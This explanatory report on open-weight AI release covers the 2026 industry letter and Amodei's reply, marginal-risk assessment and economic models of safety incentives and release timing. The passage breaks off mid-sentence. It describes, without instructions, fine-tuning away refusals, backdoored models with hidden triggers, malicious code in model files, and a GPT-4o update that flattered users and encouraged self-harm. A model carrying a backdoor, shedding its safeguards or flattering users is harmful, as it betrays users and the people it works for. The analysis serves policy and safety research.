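# Do open-weight model ecosystems discourage or encourage harmful AI models?

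## What open-weight release is, and what the two sides claim

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that store what the model learned from its training data. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking or informing the developer. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests.

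Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether open release leads to more harmful AI models or fewer. Supporters argue that outside testers and competitors expose bad models and push developers to fix them. Critics argue that open release gives people who will misuse them access to dangerous abilities, and that nobody can take the files back.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from models that outsiders cannot access to releases that include the weights, training data and code with no limits on use. Most downloadable models fall in between, because the developer releases only the weights. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's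 definition requires. Outside researchers who have only the weights can test how a model behaves and examine its internals, but they cannot trace a bad behaviour back to the data behind it.

### What people do with the weights

Many users run a model as it comes. Others fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to adjust its weights so that similar outputs become more likely. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. According to AI Central, this takes only hours on one high-end graphics processor. People also merge models by combining their weights, and compress them by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, which can let the model run on much cheaper hardware. Each of these methods produces a derivative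 model, which people also modify to make further derivatives.

Much of this exchange happens on model hubs, sites where people publish and download models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, one such hub, hosts more than 3 million models and that the chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for it in September 2026.

The main Western developers are Google (the Gemma models), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* lists others, including Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. Chinese models have the larger share of use on at least one measure. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that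 passes requests on to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and Chinese firms built seven of those eight. The count covers only OpenRouter traffic, so it excludes people who run models on their own machines.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five ways open release differs from closed. More people get access, they can customise the model more deeply, and they can run it locally, which keeps sensitive data on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw access and cannot see or moderate how people use the model. The first three differences account for most of the benefits, and all five affect the risks.

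Two OpenAI releases illustrate the loss of control. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

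### Three kinds of harmful model

In this report, a harmful model is one that gives serious help with harmful acts or behaves harmfully itself. At least three kinds of model fit this definition, and openness affects them differently.

**A model can be dangerous as released.** For example, it might be able to give real help with a cyberattack and have weak or missing safeguards. The fault is in the original file, so anyone who tests that file might find it, and one identifiable developer is accountable for it.

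**A safety-stripped derivative starts from a model with working safeguards.** Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A person running the model at home can leave the filters out. The refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but further training can overwrite them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a professional team can strip a model and repost it for ordinary users who lack the skill to do it themselves. (Z.ai, itself an open-weight developer, co-wrote that framework.) They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A downstream firm that customises a model may therefore weaken its safeguards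 by accident.

**People can download a tampered model without knowing it.** The most common worry is a backdoor, which makes the model do what an attacker wants when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model behaves normally otherwise, so tests on ordinary inputs will miss the backdoor. Attackers can also hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes part of the problem to model files being large, opaque and hard to inspect, and recommends defences from ordinary software security such as digital signatures and provenance labels. These can confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. The SafeTensors file format blocks the hidden-code attack, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic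 Action* (2026) notes that it does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model.

When a tester reports that a model has a backdoor, a company using it will delete its copy. But if the tester reports that a model will help with anything, somebody looking for a model that never refuses will take that as a recommendation.

Competition for users can discourage harm to the users themselves, as when a model leaks a firm's data or encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves. Users have reason to avoid such models if they know about them. Third-party harm falls on people who neither made, bought nor chose the model. A woman whose face someone puts into a fake pornographic image is not a customer of anyone involved, so she can't respond by switching to a competitor. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential consequences of the risks they create.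 For third-party harm, something else has to make developers bear the consequences: a hub that removes the model, a law, a lawsuit, or buyers who care about strangers.

### The July 2026 letter

In late July 2026, Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model, and Washington was considering tighter controls on AI in response to the progress of Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

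Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper AI, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. Its safety argument has three parts. First, the signatories say that closed models are not safe by default, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Second, they say that open weights let a broad community examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as open-source programmers did for software. Third, they say that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. They also concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

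The software comparison is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. Bengio and colleagues agree that a wider pool of testers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely, but not certain. A closed provider can then roll out a fix to all its users at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, which users of a model with its safeguards removed don't want to do.

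Some supporters of openness make a stronger claim than the letter does, that open competition discourages harm. The signatories credit competition with innovation, lower prices and a wider spread of benefits, but they do not say that it puts harmful models at a disadvantage. Supporters who make the stronger claim have to show this, and it is far from obvious, since developers can also compete by charging less or by making models that refuse fewer requests.

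### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

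He disagrees with the letter on two points. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. Software defenders can sometimes patch a hole within days of finding it, but nobody can protect a population that fast.

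Amodei proposes mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

The two documents disagree less than the debate around them suggests. Amodei disputes a claim about what openness "necessarily" does, but the signatories wrote, more cautiously, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His argument about biology is also conjecture, and he says that testing should settle such questions. They mainly differ on what to do before the results are in. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants models tested before release.

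The extent of his support for open models depends on which ones count as having "dangerous capabilities". The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so someone who supports only harmless models might soon have no leading ones to support. Alexander is less worried than Amodei about biology. Most bioterrorists have killed nobody, and he expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more so, which would give governments a small disaster to react to first. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no warning comes. Even with a warning, a ban after the first attack would not reach copies that people already hold.

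Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and startups want a cheaper alternative to paying per request. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut its prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing a stock-market listing. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's commercial interests, since chip controls and action against distillation protect the investment in training a leading model. Amodei wrote that he had never aimed to shield American AI companies from competition.

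Commercial interest does not predict every company's position, though. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days, even though both depend on closed models, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. By then the letter had become a show of allegiance as well as an argument, so the growth of the list to more than 270 companies is poor evidence for or against the safety of open-weight models.

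### Marginal risk

Suppose a tester shows that an open-weight model will explain how to culture a dangerous microbe. Whether the release made anyone less safe depends on what people could do already. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk: the risk a release adds beyond existing technology, closed models or some other relevant baseline. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
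2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

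They tried the method on two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person and run them on a laptop or a phone, and victims had already come to harm. The cyber judgment is less convincing now. It was based partly on the lack of known cases, as of early 2024, of attackers using open models this way, and models have since become much better at hacking. This doesn't undermine the method, because its sixth step is meant to expose such assumptions.

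How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on the baseline. A capable model may add a great deal compared with a web search, but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards a clever user can bypass with prompts. If the baseline is the open models already available, it rises with every release. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case where each of ten releases raises a risk by 5 percent over the level before it, the total rise is about 63 percent, but a developer who compares its model only with the previous one would find a rise of just 5 percent.

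### What each claim needs

Each side's argument is a series of linked claims that can be tested separately. Both arguments can be right at once. For example, firms might drop a model after testers find that it leaks data, while other people download a copy with its safeguards removed.

For openness to discourage harmful models, four things have to happen:

1. **Outsiders find the harm.** Access to weights plainly helps, though less with backdoors, which stay silent until the trigger comes.
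2. **Someone publishes the finding.** A firm that tests a model privately and rejects it protects only itself. Publication has a cost as well, since a report on how to break an open model also reaches attackers, and the developer cannot patch the copies they hold.
3. **Users or hosts move away.** Users need a comparable alternative and a reason to care, which is where third-party harm causes trouble. Hubs can act even when users do not.
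4. **Developers change course.** Losing users has to hurt the developer enough to alter its next model. It is unclear how much a lost download costs a company that gives its weights away.

For openness to encourage harm, four different things have to be true:

1. **A developer releases a dangerous ability.** If the model does not have the ability, and nobody can cheaply train it in, the rest of the chain has nothing to act on.
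2. **The safeguards fail or somebody removes them.** Here the question is tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives when someone with the weights tries to get rid of it.
3. **People use the ability who had no equal substitute.** This is marginal risk again. It also depends on hardware, because the largest models need computing power and expertise that most individuals lack, which leads Tse and colleagues to see the risk at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced actors.
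4. **Nobody can undo the release.** The letter's signatories and Amodei agree on this one. A hub can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but determined ones can find the file elsewhere. Staging a release only moves the point of no return. Z.ai had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and published the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete; after that, it had no way to recall them.

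## Economic models of whether competition pays for safety

Competition can discourage harmful AI models only if someone earns or saves money by making a model safer. Economists study this with game-theoretic models, in which they specify a few decision-makers, their costs and the order in which they act, then work out what each would do to maximise profit. The four models below use assumed cost and revenue formulas rather than formulas estimated from company data, so their results show which incentives follow from which assumptions but give little information about the size of the effects in real markets.

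### One developer and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts each agency's costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes damage the agency's reputation or lead to a penalty from a regulator.

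The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Before the access fee, each firm's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b/n^β

- **c** is the cost of one unit, such as one booking, including the cost of accidents.
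- **a** is what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model.
- **n** is the effective number of safety-training examples, where 1 stands for the model's baseline safety.
- **b** is the extra cost per unit at that baseline.
- **β** sets how quickly accidents fall as the number of examples grows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is $4, b is $1 and β is 0.5. With baseline safety only, a booking costs the agency $5. With 100 effective examples it costs $4.10, and with 10,000 it costs $4.01. The first 100 examples save 90 cents per booking and the next 9,900 save another 9 cents, so at some point further training costs more than it saves.

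A firm's own examples count in full because they match its business. The developer's examples are more general, so Tsoy discounts them by raising their number to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own. However, the developer's examples help every firm.

Competition gives each firm an extra reason to invest in safety. An agency that lowers its costs through safety training saves money on each booking and can also take sales from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales even though they add little to the industry's total profit. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise joint profit. For example, Tsoy's formulas imply that, with β at 0.5, five firms whose products have a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would each aim for about 76 percent more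 effective examples than the level that maximises industry profit.

More competitors do not always make products safer. If the number of firms in that example rises from two to five while the market stays the same size, each firm's target falls by about 22 percent, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a given cut in its unit cost. The developer, however, has reason to do more safety training, because its training now benefits more paying customers. With enough firms, the developer may do so much that the firms do none of their own.

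The level of spending that maximises industry profit is also a low standard. Tsoy compares the firms' spending with the level that maximises market welfare, which counts the benefit to consumers as well as industry profit. Firms exceed this level only when competition is strong enough, and the five firms in the example spend less than that. Even market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

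The developer may invest too little by either standard. Its safety training makes the model more valuable to every firm, but the developer captures only part of that value in bargaining. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the discount is again a power of one half. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, the developer uses a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. The finished products are no less safe in this case, because the firms make up the shortfall, but each firm pays separately for work the developer could have done once.

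These results depend on the developer earning access fees and on accidents costing the downstream firms money. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that no firm gains enough from AI to drive out the others, and that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. That last assumption is more plausible for training that reduces wrong legal advice than for training that makes a model refuse requests, because some users dislike refusals. The analysis covers everyday errors that decline steadily with more training data. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show whether a market would prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

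### When the weights are free

Firms may pay nothing to use an open-weight model, in which case its developer lacks the incentive that motivates the developer in Tsoy's model. Tsoy briefly discusses open models in an appendix. If firms keep using a closed model but could switch to an open one, they can negotiate a lower fee without changing anyone's safety investment. If they use an open model with only baseline safety, the combined level of safety is "generally lower" because they lose the benefit of the closed model's extra training.

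The formulas suggest that an open model lowers safety where the closed developer was providing more than the firms would choose for themselves, which is most likely when that developer serves many firms. In the closed market, the final level of safety is the higher of what the developer provides and what the firms would choose. With the open model, the firms' choice alone determines it. Where the firms were already adding their own training, they would do more of it and reach the same level at a higher cost.

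Tsoy's paper does not model a full market for open-weight models, so further conclusions are inferences from its assumptions. An open-weight developer might still do safety training to protect its reputation or support another part of its business. All downstream firms and their customers would then get that training for free.

Firms also have a reason to keep their fixes private. In Tsoy's game, a firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs rise, so a travel agency that published a safer version of the model would help its rivals. This weakens the idea that developers in an open ecosystem share their improvements. It applies less to firms in unrelated markets, which lose nothing by sharing, or to researchers who publish for other reasons.

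Legal liability would also affect open-weight and closed developers differently. Tsoy finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to a closed developer changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the developer charges higher fees. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so it would have to absorb the cost, make the model safer or stop releasing its weights.

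### Harm to people outside the market

Tsoy's formula includes only the costs that reach the firm, so harm to third parties counts only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the firm. Tsoy does not develop this point, but it follows from the formula. Economists call such uncounted harm an externality.

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot has two faults, and each would cost $10,000 to fix. It gives customers wrong advice, which costs the agency $50,000 a year in lost business, and fraudsters can use it to write convincing fake booking emails, which cost people elsewhere $500,000 a year. An agency that cares only about profit will fix the first fault and leave the second, although the second does ten times as much damage. Competition adds to the problem, because an agency that fixes both faults spends $10,000 more than rivals that fix only the first, and gains no extra customers.

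Markets give companies some reason to prevent harm to third parties. Some safety training addresses both kinds of fault, and a company may worry about being named in a story about fraud. Tsoy also finds that higher fines for accidents increase safety investment, although they reduce profits and may slow AI adoption. But a fine only works if the harm can be traced to a person or company that can pay it, which is much harder when a fraudster runs a downloaded copy of a model at home.

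Anyone competing for users who want a model that never refuses does better by removing safeguards than by adding them.

In another appendix, Tsoy includes harm to consumers that fines do not cover, and finds that this does not always raise the level of safety investment that is best for society. Safer training lowers the firms' costs, so they produce more, and accidents that training cannot prevent increase with output. If those accidents cause most of the harm, more safety training can increase total harm. The same reasoning could apply to harm to strangers.

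### Where regulation helps and where it backfires

If the market underinvests in safety, a government could set a minimum level. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak minimum can make products less safe if it applies only to downstream firms. Its simplest game has one developer and one downstream specialist that adapts the developer's model. The two agree on how to split the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. Revenue rises with the final level of safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

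In the worked example, all the cost and revenue constants equal 1. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach a total of 0.49, the developer's best response is to add nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product and can still make a tiny profit by adding all the safety itself. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245 and the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

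Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both players in this kind of game receive part of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level of safety will backfire, while a minimum at or above that level cannot. They also show that regulating both players can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each player earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. The players could not rely on a private promise to reach these levels, because the specialist moves last and would profit by stopping short of 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

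Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's game, a minimum safety requirement for either the developer or the downstream firms never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the players fix the revenue split before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it invests less in safety. Tsoy's firms negotiate after seeing how much the developer has invested, so a developer that invests less cannot charge as much.

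Neither order fits a developer that publishes its weights and takes no share of the revenue. Under Laufer and colleagues' formulas, such a developer would already invest nothing in safety, so a weak rule for downstream firms could not reduce its effort. The drawback of openness here is that the specialist must do all the safety work, even if the developer could do it more cheaply. For example, if the developer's costs were half the specialist's, an equal revenue split would produce safety of 0.75, while giving the developer nothing would produce only 0.5.

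### When newcomers face less scrutiny

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) found that safety requirements can make it easier for new companies to enter a market if the established company faces the stricter requirement, although people often worry that such requirements keep new companies out. In their model, each company has a set of training examples and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. These answers sometimes conflict, so a company that must be safer gives up some performance. The established company has to be safer to protect its reputation, because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

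The newcomer can devote more of its data to performance, so it can match the established company with a smaller dataset, even if the established company has unlimited data. In a setting based on language models, once the established company's dataset is large enough, the amount of data the newcomer needs grows with the 0.75 power of that dataset's size. If the established company's data grows 16-fold, the newcomer needs 8 times as much. For still larger datasets, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing. The newcomer needs more data when the two companies' safety requirements are closer together.

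This finding complicates the argument that competition puts harmful models at a disadvantage. Concern for its reputation can lead a well-known company to make its model safer, but it can lose users as a result if a less closely watched rival's model performs better. The finding rests on strong simplifications. The companies train linear regressions, which are far simpler than language models, and the newcomer succeeds by matching the established company's performance.

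Open release would probably strengthen the effect, though Jagadeesan and colleagues do not model open weights. Someone who fine-tunes a published model skips most of the expensive training, and an anonymous uploader has little reputation to lose.

### Who has money to spend on safety

Closed developers earn money from subscriptions, payments from companies that want to customise a model, and fees for each token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes), according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*. This money helps them recover the large cost of training. A developer that gives its weights away forgoes much of this income and has to benefit in some other way.

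*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents the other benefit as reputation. In the paper, a developer chooses how open to make a model, and as openness increases, the developer gives up its share of the revenue in exchange for a reputational reward. Suppose the finished product earns $100, the developer's share is 50 percent and the reputational reward is worth 15 percent of the revenue. A closed release brings the developer $50, a fully open one $15 and one halfway between them $32.50. Openness also saves the developer money, because users run the model on their own hardware. On balance, developers of high-performing models tend to keep them closed, while those with weaker models often make them at least partly open so that specialists can improve them.

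A regulator in this game decides how open a model must be to count as open source and penalizes models that fall short. A large enough penalty can lead a developer to open its model. If the penalty is too small for the standard, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both the developer and the specialist worse off. If the standard and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

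Qiu and colleagues leave safety risks out of their analysis but say that a regulator would have to consider them. In their formula, the reputational reward depends on how well the finished model performs, so a developer gains nothing by making it safer. In practice, reputation could help support safety work, but only if outsiders can tell which models are safer and reward their developers. Developers could also fund safety work by charging users, but the law may discourage this. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties but denies the exemption to open-source products that make money, so a developer that began charging users could lose it.

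The available data suggest that open models earn little for the amount of use they get. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers activity on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models processed an average of 20.67 percent of the tokens but brought in 4.18 percent of the revenue, calculated from usage and listed prices. Weighted by use, their prices averaged about 16 percent of closed models' prices. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, compared with $76,000 for DeepSeek's, the most of any open-model developer.

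More recent figures from Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, support the same conclusion. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of Vercel's token volume in June but less than 4 percent of spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 32 percent of the volume and 61 percent of the spending, so customers paid more than 13 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones.

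Even this small revenue does not all go to the developers. When customers use an open model through a service, they pay the company that hosts it, which may have no connection to the developer. Nagle and Yue found DeepSeek-V3 available from 16 hosts, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition keeps prices low and discourages hosts from paying for extra monitoring unless customers want it.

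OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market that Nagle and Yue studied, and its data exclude chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and models that people run themselves. The usage share has probably changed since 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models account for 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify, but it does not give their share of revenue.

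A developer that earns little from a model may still have money for safety. Google and Alibaba, for example, release open-weight models but can pay for safety work with income from their other large businesses. How much they spend depends on how much the release benefits the rest of the company, and losing users of a free model may not reduce that benefit much. Downstream firms also have money to spend, since an open model costs them about a sixth as much as a closed one. They could put some of the savings into safety, but they have a financial reason to do so mainly for faults that hurt their customers.

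## Formal models of scrutiny, racing and the timing of release

A developer with little money for safety could still end up with a safer model if outsiders look for its flaws for free. The signatories of Nvidia's letter rely on this idea, which comes from software security. Experts in that field have long rejected "security by obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works, because they think secrecy keeps out people who would report flaws. Companies that prefer secrecy reply that openness also shows attackers which weaknesses to exploit.

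### Who finds a flaw first

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this disagreement as a game. In the simplest version, two people look for flaws in two systems that differ only in the cost of examining them, which is zero for the open system and k for the closed one. Each searcher is either well-meaning, and reports a flaw so that someone can fix it, or malicious, and exploits or sells it. Each picks a system without knowing what the other will do. A searcher who has a system to themselves is certain to find the flaw first. If both pick the same system, the more skilled searcher is more likely to find it first.

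Malicious searchers gain more from a flaw. Criminals can extort millions of dollars with ransomware, while a researcher who reports a flaw gets a modest payment or a better reputation. A searcher will pay to examine the closed system only if:

reward × (chance of being first in the closed system − chance of being first in the open one) > k

Suppose it costs $10,000 to examine the closed system, and a flaw is worth $20,000 to a well-meaning searcher and $100,000 to a malicious one. The well-meaning searcher will pay only if the closed system improves the chance of being first by more than 50 percentage points, while the malicious searcher will pay for any improvement over 10 points. The closed system therefore attracts a larger share of malicious searchers, which economists call adverse selection.

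Park and Park prove that if the malicious reward is at least twice the cost k, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have a malicious finder than one found in the open system. If k is more than half the malicious reward, it may not be worthwhile for anyone to look for flaws in the closed system.

This does not yet show that closed systems suffer more attacks, because fewer people may search them. Park and Park therefore extend the game to many systems and many searchers, whose motivation varies. With enough searchers, someone almost always finds a flaw in every system, and malicious searchers are then more likely to find it first in any closed system than in any open one.

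How many searchers are enough depends mainly on how much the two groups' rewards differ. Park and Park calculated this number for cases where one searcher in five is malicious. If well-meaning searchers earn half as much as malicious ones on average, the number ranges from 6 to 28. If they earn 95 percent as much, it ranges from 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, so fewer searchers may be enough.

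The result also assumes that both groups have the same spread of skill and that at least a few well-meaning searchers can examine the open system for free. If no one can do so for free, the proof for very large crowds may fail, although Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. Openness also doesn't keep malicious searchers out. If people can search as many systems as they like, they all search every open system, and malicious searchers succeed first one time in five, which is their share of the crowd.

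### Applying the result to open weights

Park and Park use "open" to mean cheap and safe to examine. A company that promises not to sue researchers and pays them for reports makes its system more open in this sense, even if it publishes nothing. A closed-weight developer could get some of the same benefit by welcoming testers, although the testers would see less than they could with the weights. Conversely, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people can't examine them for free.

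A bigger problem is that Park and Park count a system as safer when a well-meaning searcher finds the flaw first, without modeling whether the flaw is then fixed. That simplification is reasonable when the owner can fix every copy, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

Suppose well-meaning searchers find a flaw before malicious ones do 90 percent of the time with an open-weight model and 70 percent of the time with a closed one, and the closed provider then fixes the flaw for all its users. The open-weight model protects more of its users only if at least 78 percent of them install a corrected version (0.7 divided by 0.9 is about 0.78). The percentages are made up, but they show that an advantage in finding flaws can disappear if users are slow to update.

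The difficulty of repair could also change where people search. Park and Park suggest that well-meaning searchers may gain less from reporting a flaw when a fix is unlikely, and that this would strengthen their result. That follows if the reward falls equally for all systems. But with AI models, the reward might fall mostly for open-weight ones, and some well-meaning searchers might then prefer to search closed models because somebody can repair them.

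The game fits some faults much better than others. With a backdoor, attackers and defenders compete to find the same hidden flaw. But someone who wants weapon instructions from a model doesn't need to find them before anyone else does. Even if a tester is first to report that the model can give them, that doesn't prevent misuse, because the old copies still work. To prevent it, testers have to find the dangerous ability before the developer publishes the weights.

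### Who gains from immediate release

Holding back the weights gives testers and defenders time, but it also keeps the model from people who could use it for defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which groups a delay holds up the most. The model starts with a laboratory that has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Three groups might use it:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group.
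- **Opportunists**, who would misuse the model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble.
- **Defenders**, meaning the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

Withholding the weights doesn't stop people from getting a similar ability some other way. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or wait for a comparable foreign release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, so the probability that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the weights gives the ability to everyone at once, so what it adds for a group after t years is:

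added capability = q × e^(−λt)

- **q** is how useful the model is to that group.
- **λ** is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. The average wait is 1/λ years.
- **t** is the number of years after the decision.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists have a rate close to zero. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, so that q is 1, the formula gives these values:

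| Group | λ | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists | near 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The table shows that open release helps opportunists most, and that it helps defenders more than it helps the most capable adversaries, many of whom would have found a substitute anyway. Supporters of open release could cite the gain to defenders and critics the gain to opportunists, but neither would show whether release does more good than harm, because the formula measures only who gains an ability and not what they do with it.

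Comparing the totals requires a value for each group's gain. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands. After one year, release then has a net benefit of about 0.11 before counting the opportunists. Once they are counted, release does more harm than good if a unit of capability causes more than about 0.11 times as much harm in opportunists' hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands. If defenders get twice as much protection from each unit, that threshold rises to about 0.61. These calculations leave out the other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

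The advantage for defenders over sophisticated adversaries also depends on the rates. Commey's own baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (q of 1.10, against 0.95 for defenders), which narrows the gap between the one-year figures, to 0.43 and 0.47. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes slowly, at a rate of 0.2, and defenders quickly, at 1.5, so release adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

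### Four ways to release a model

Commey goes on to compare four release policies in a fuller model, which adds up benefits and harms over time and gives less weight to later years. It also charges open release a one-off cost because nobody can recall the copies. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them:

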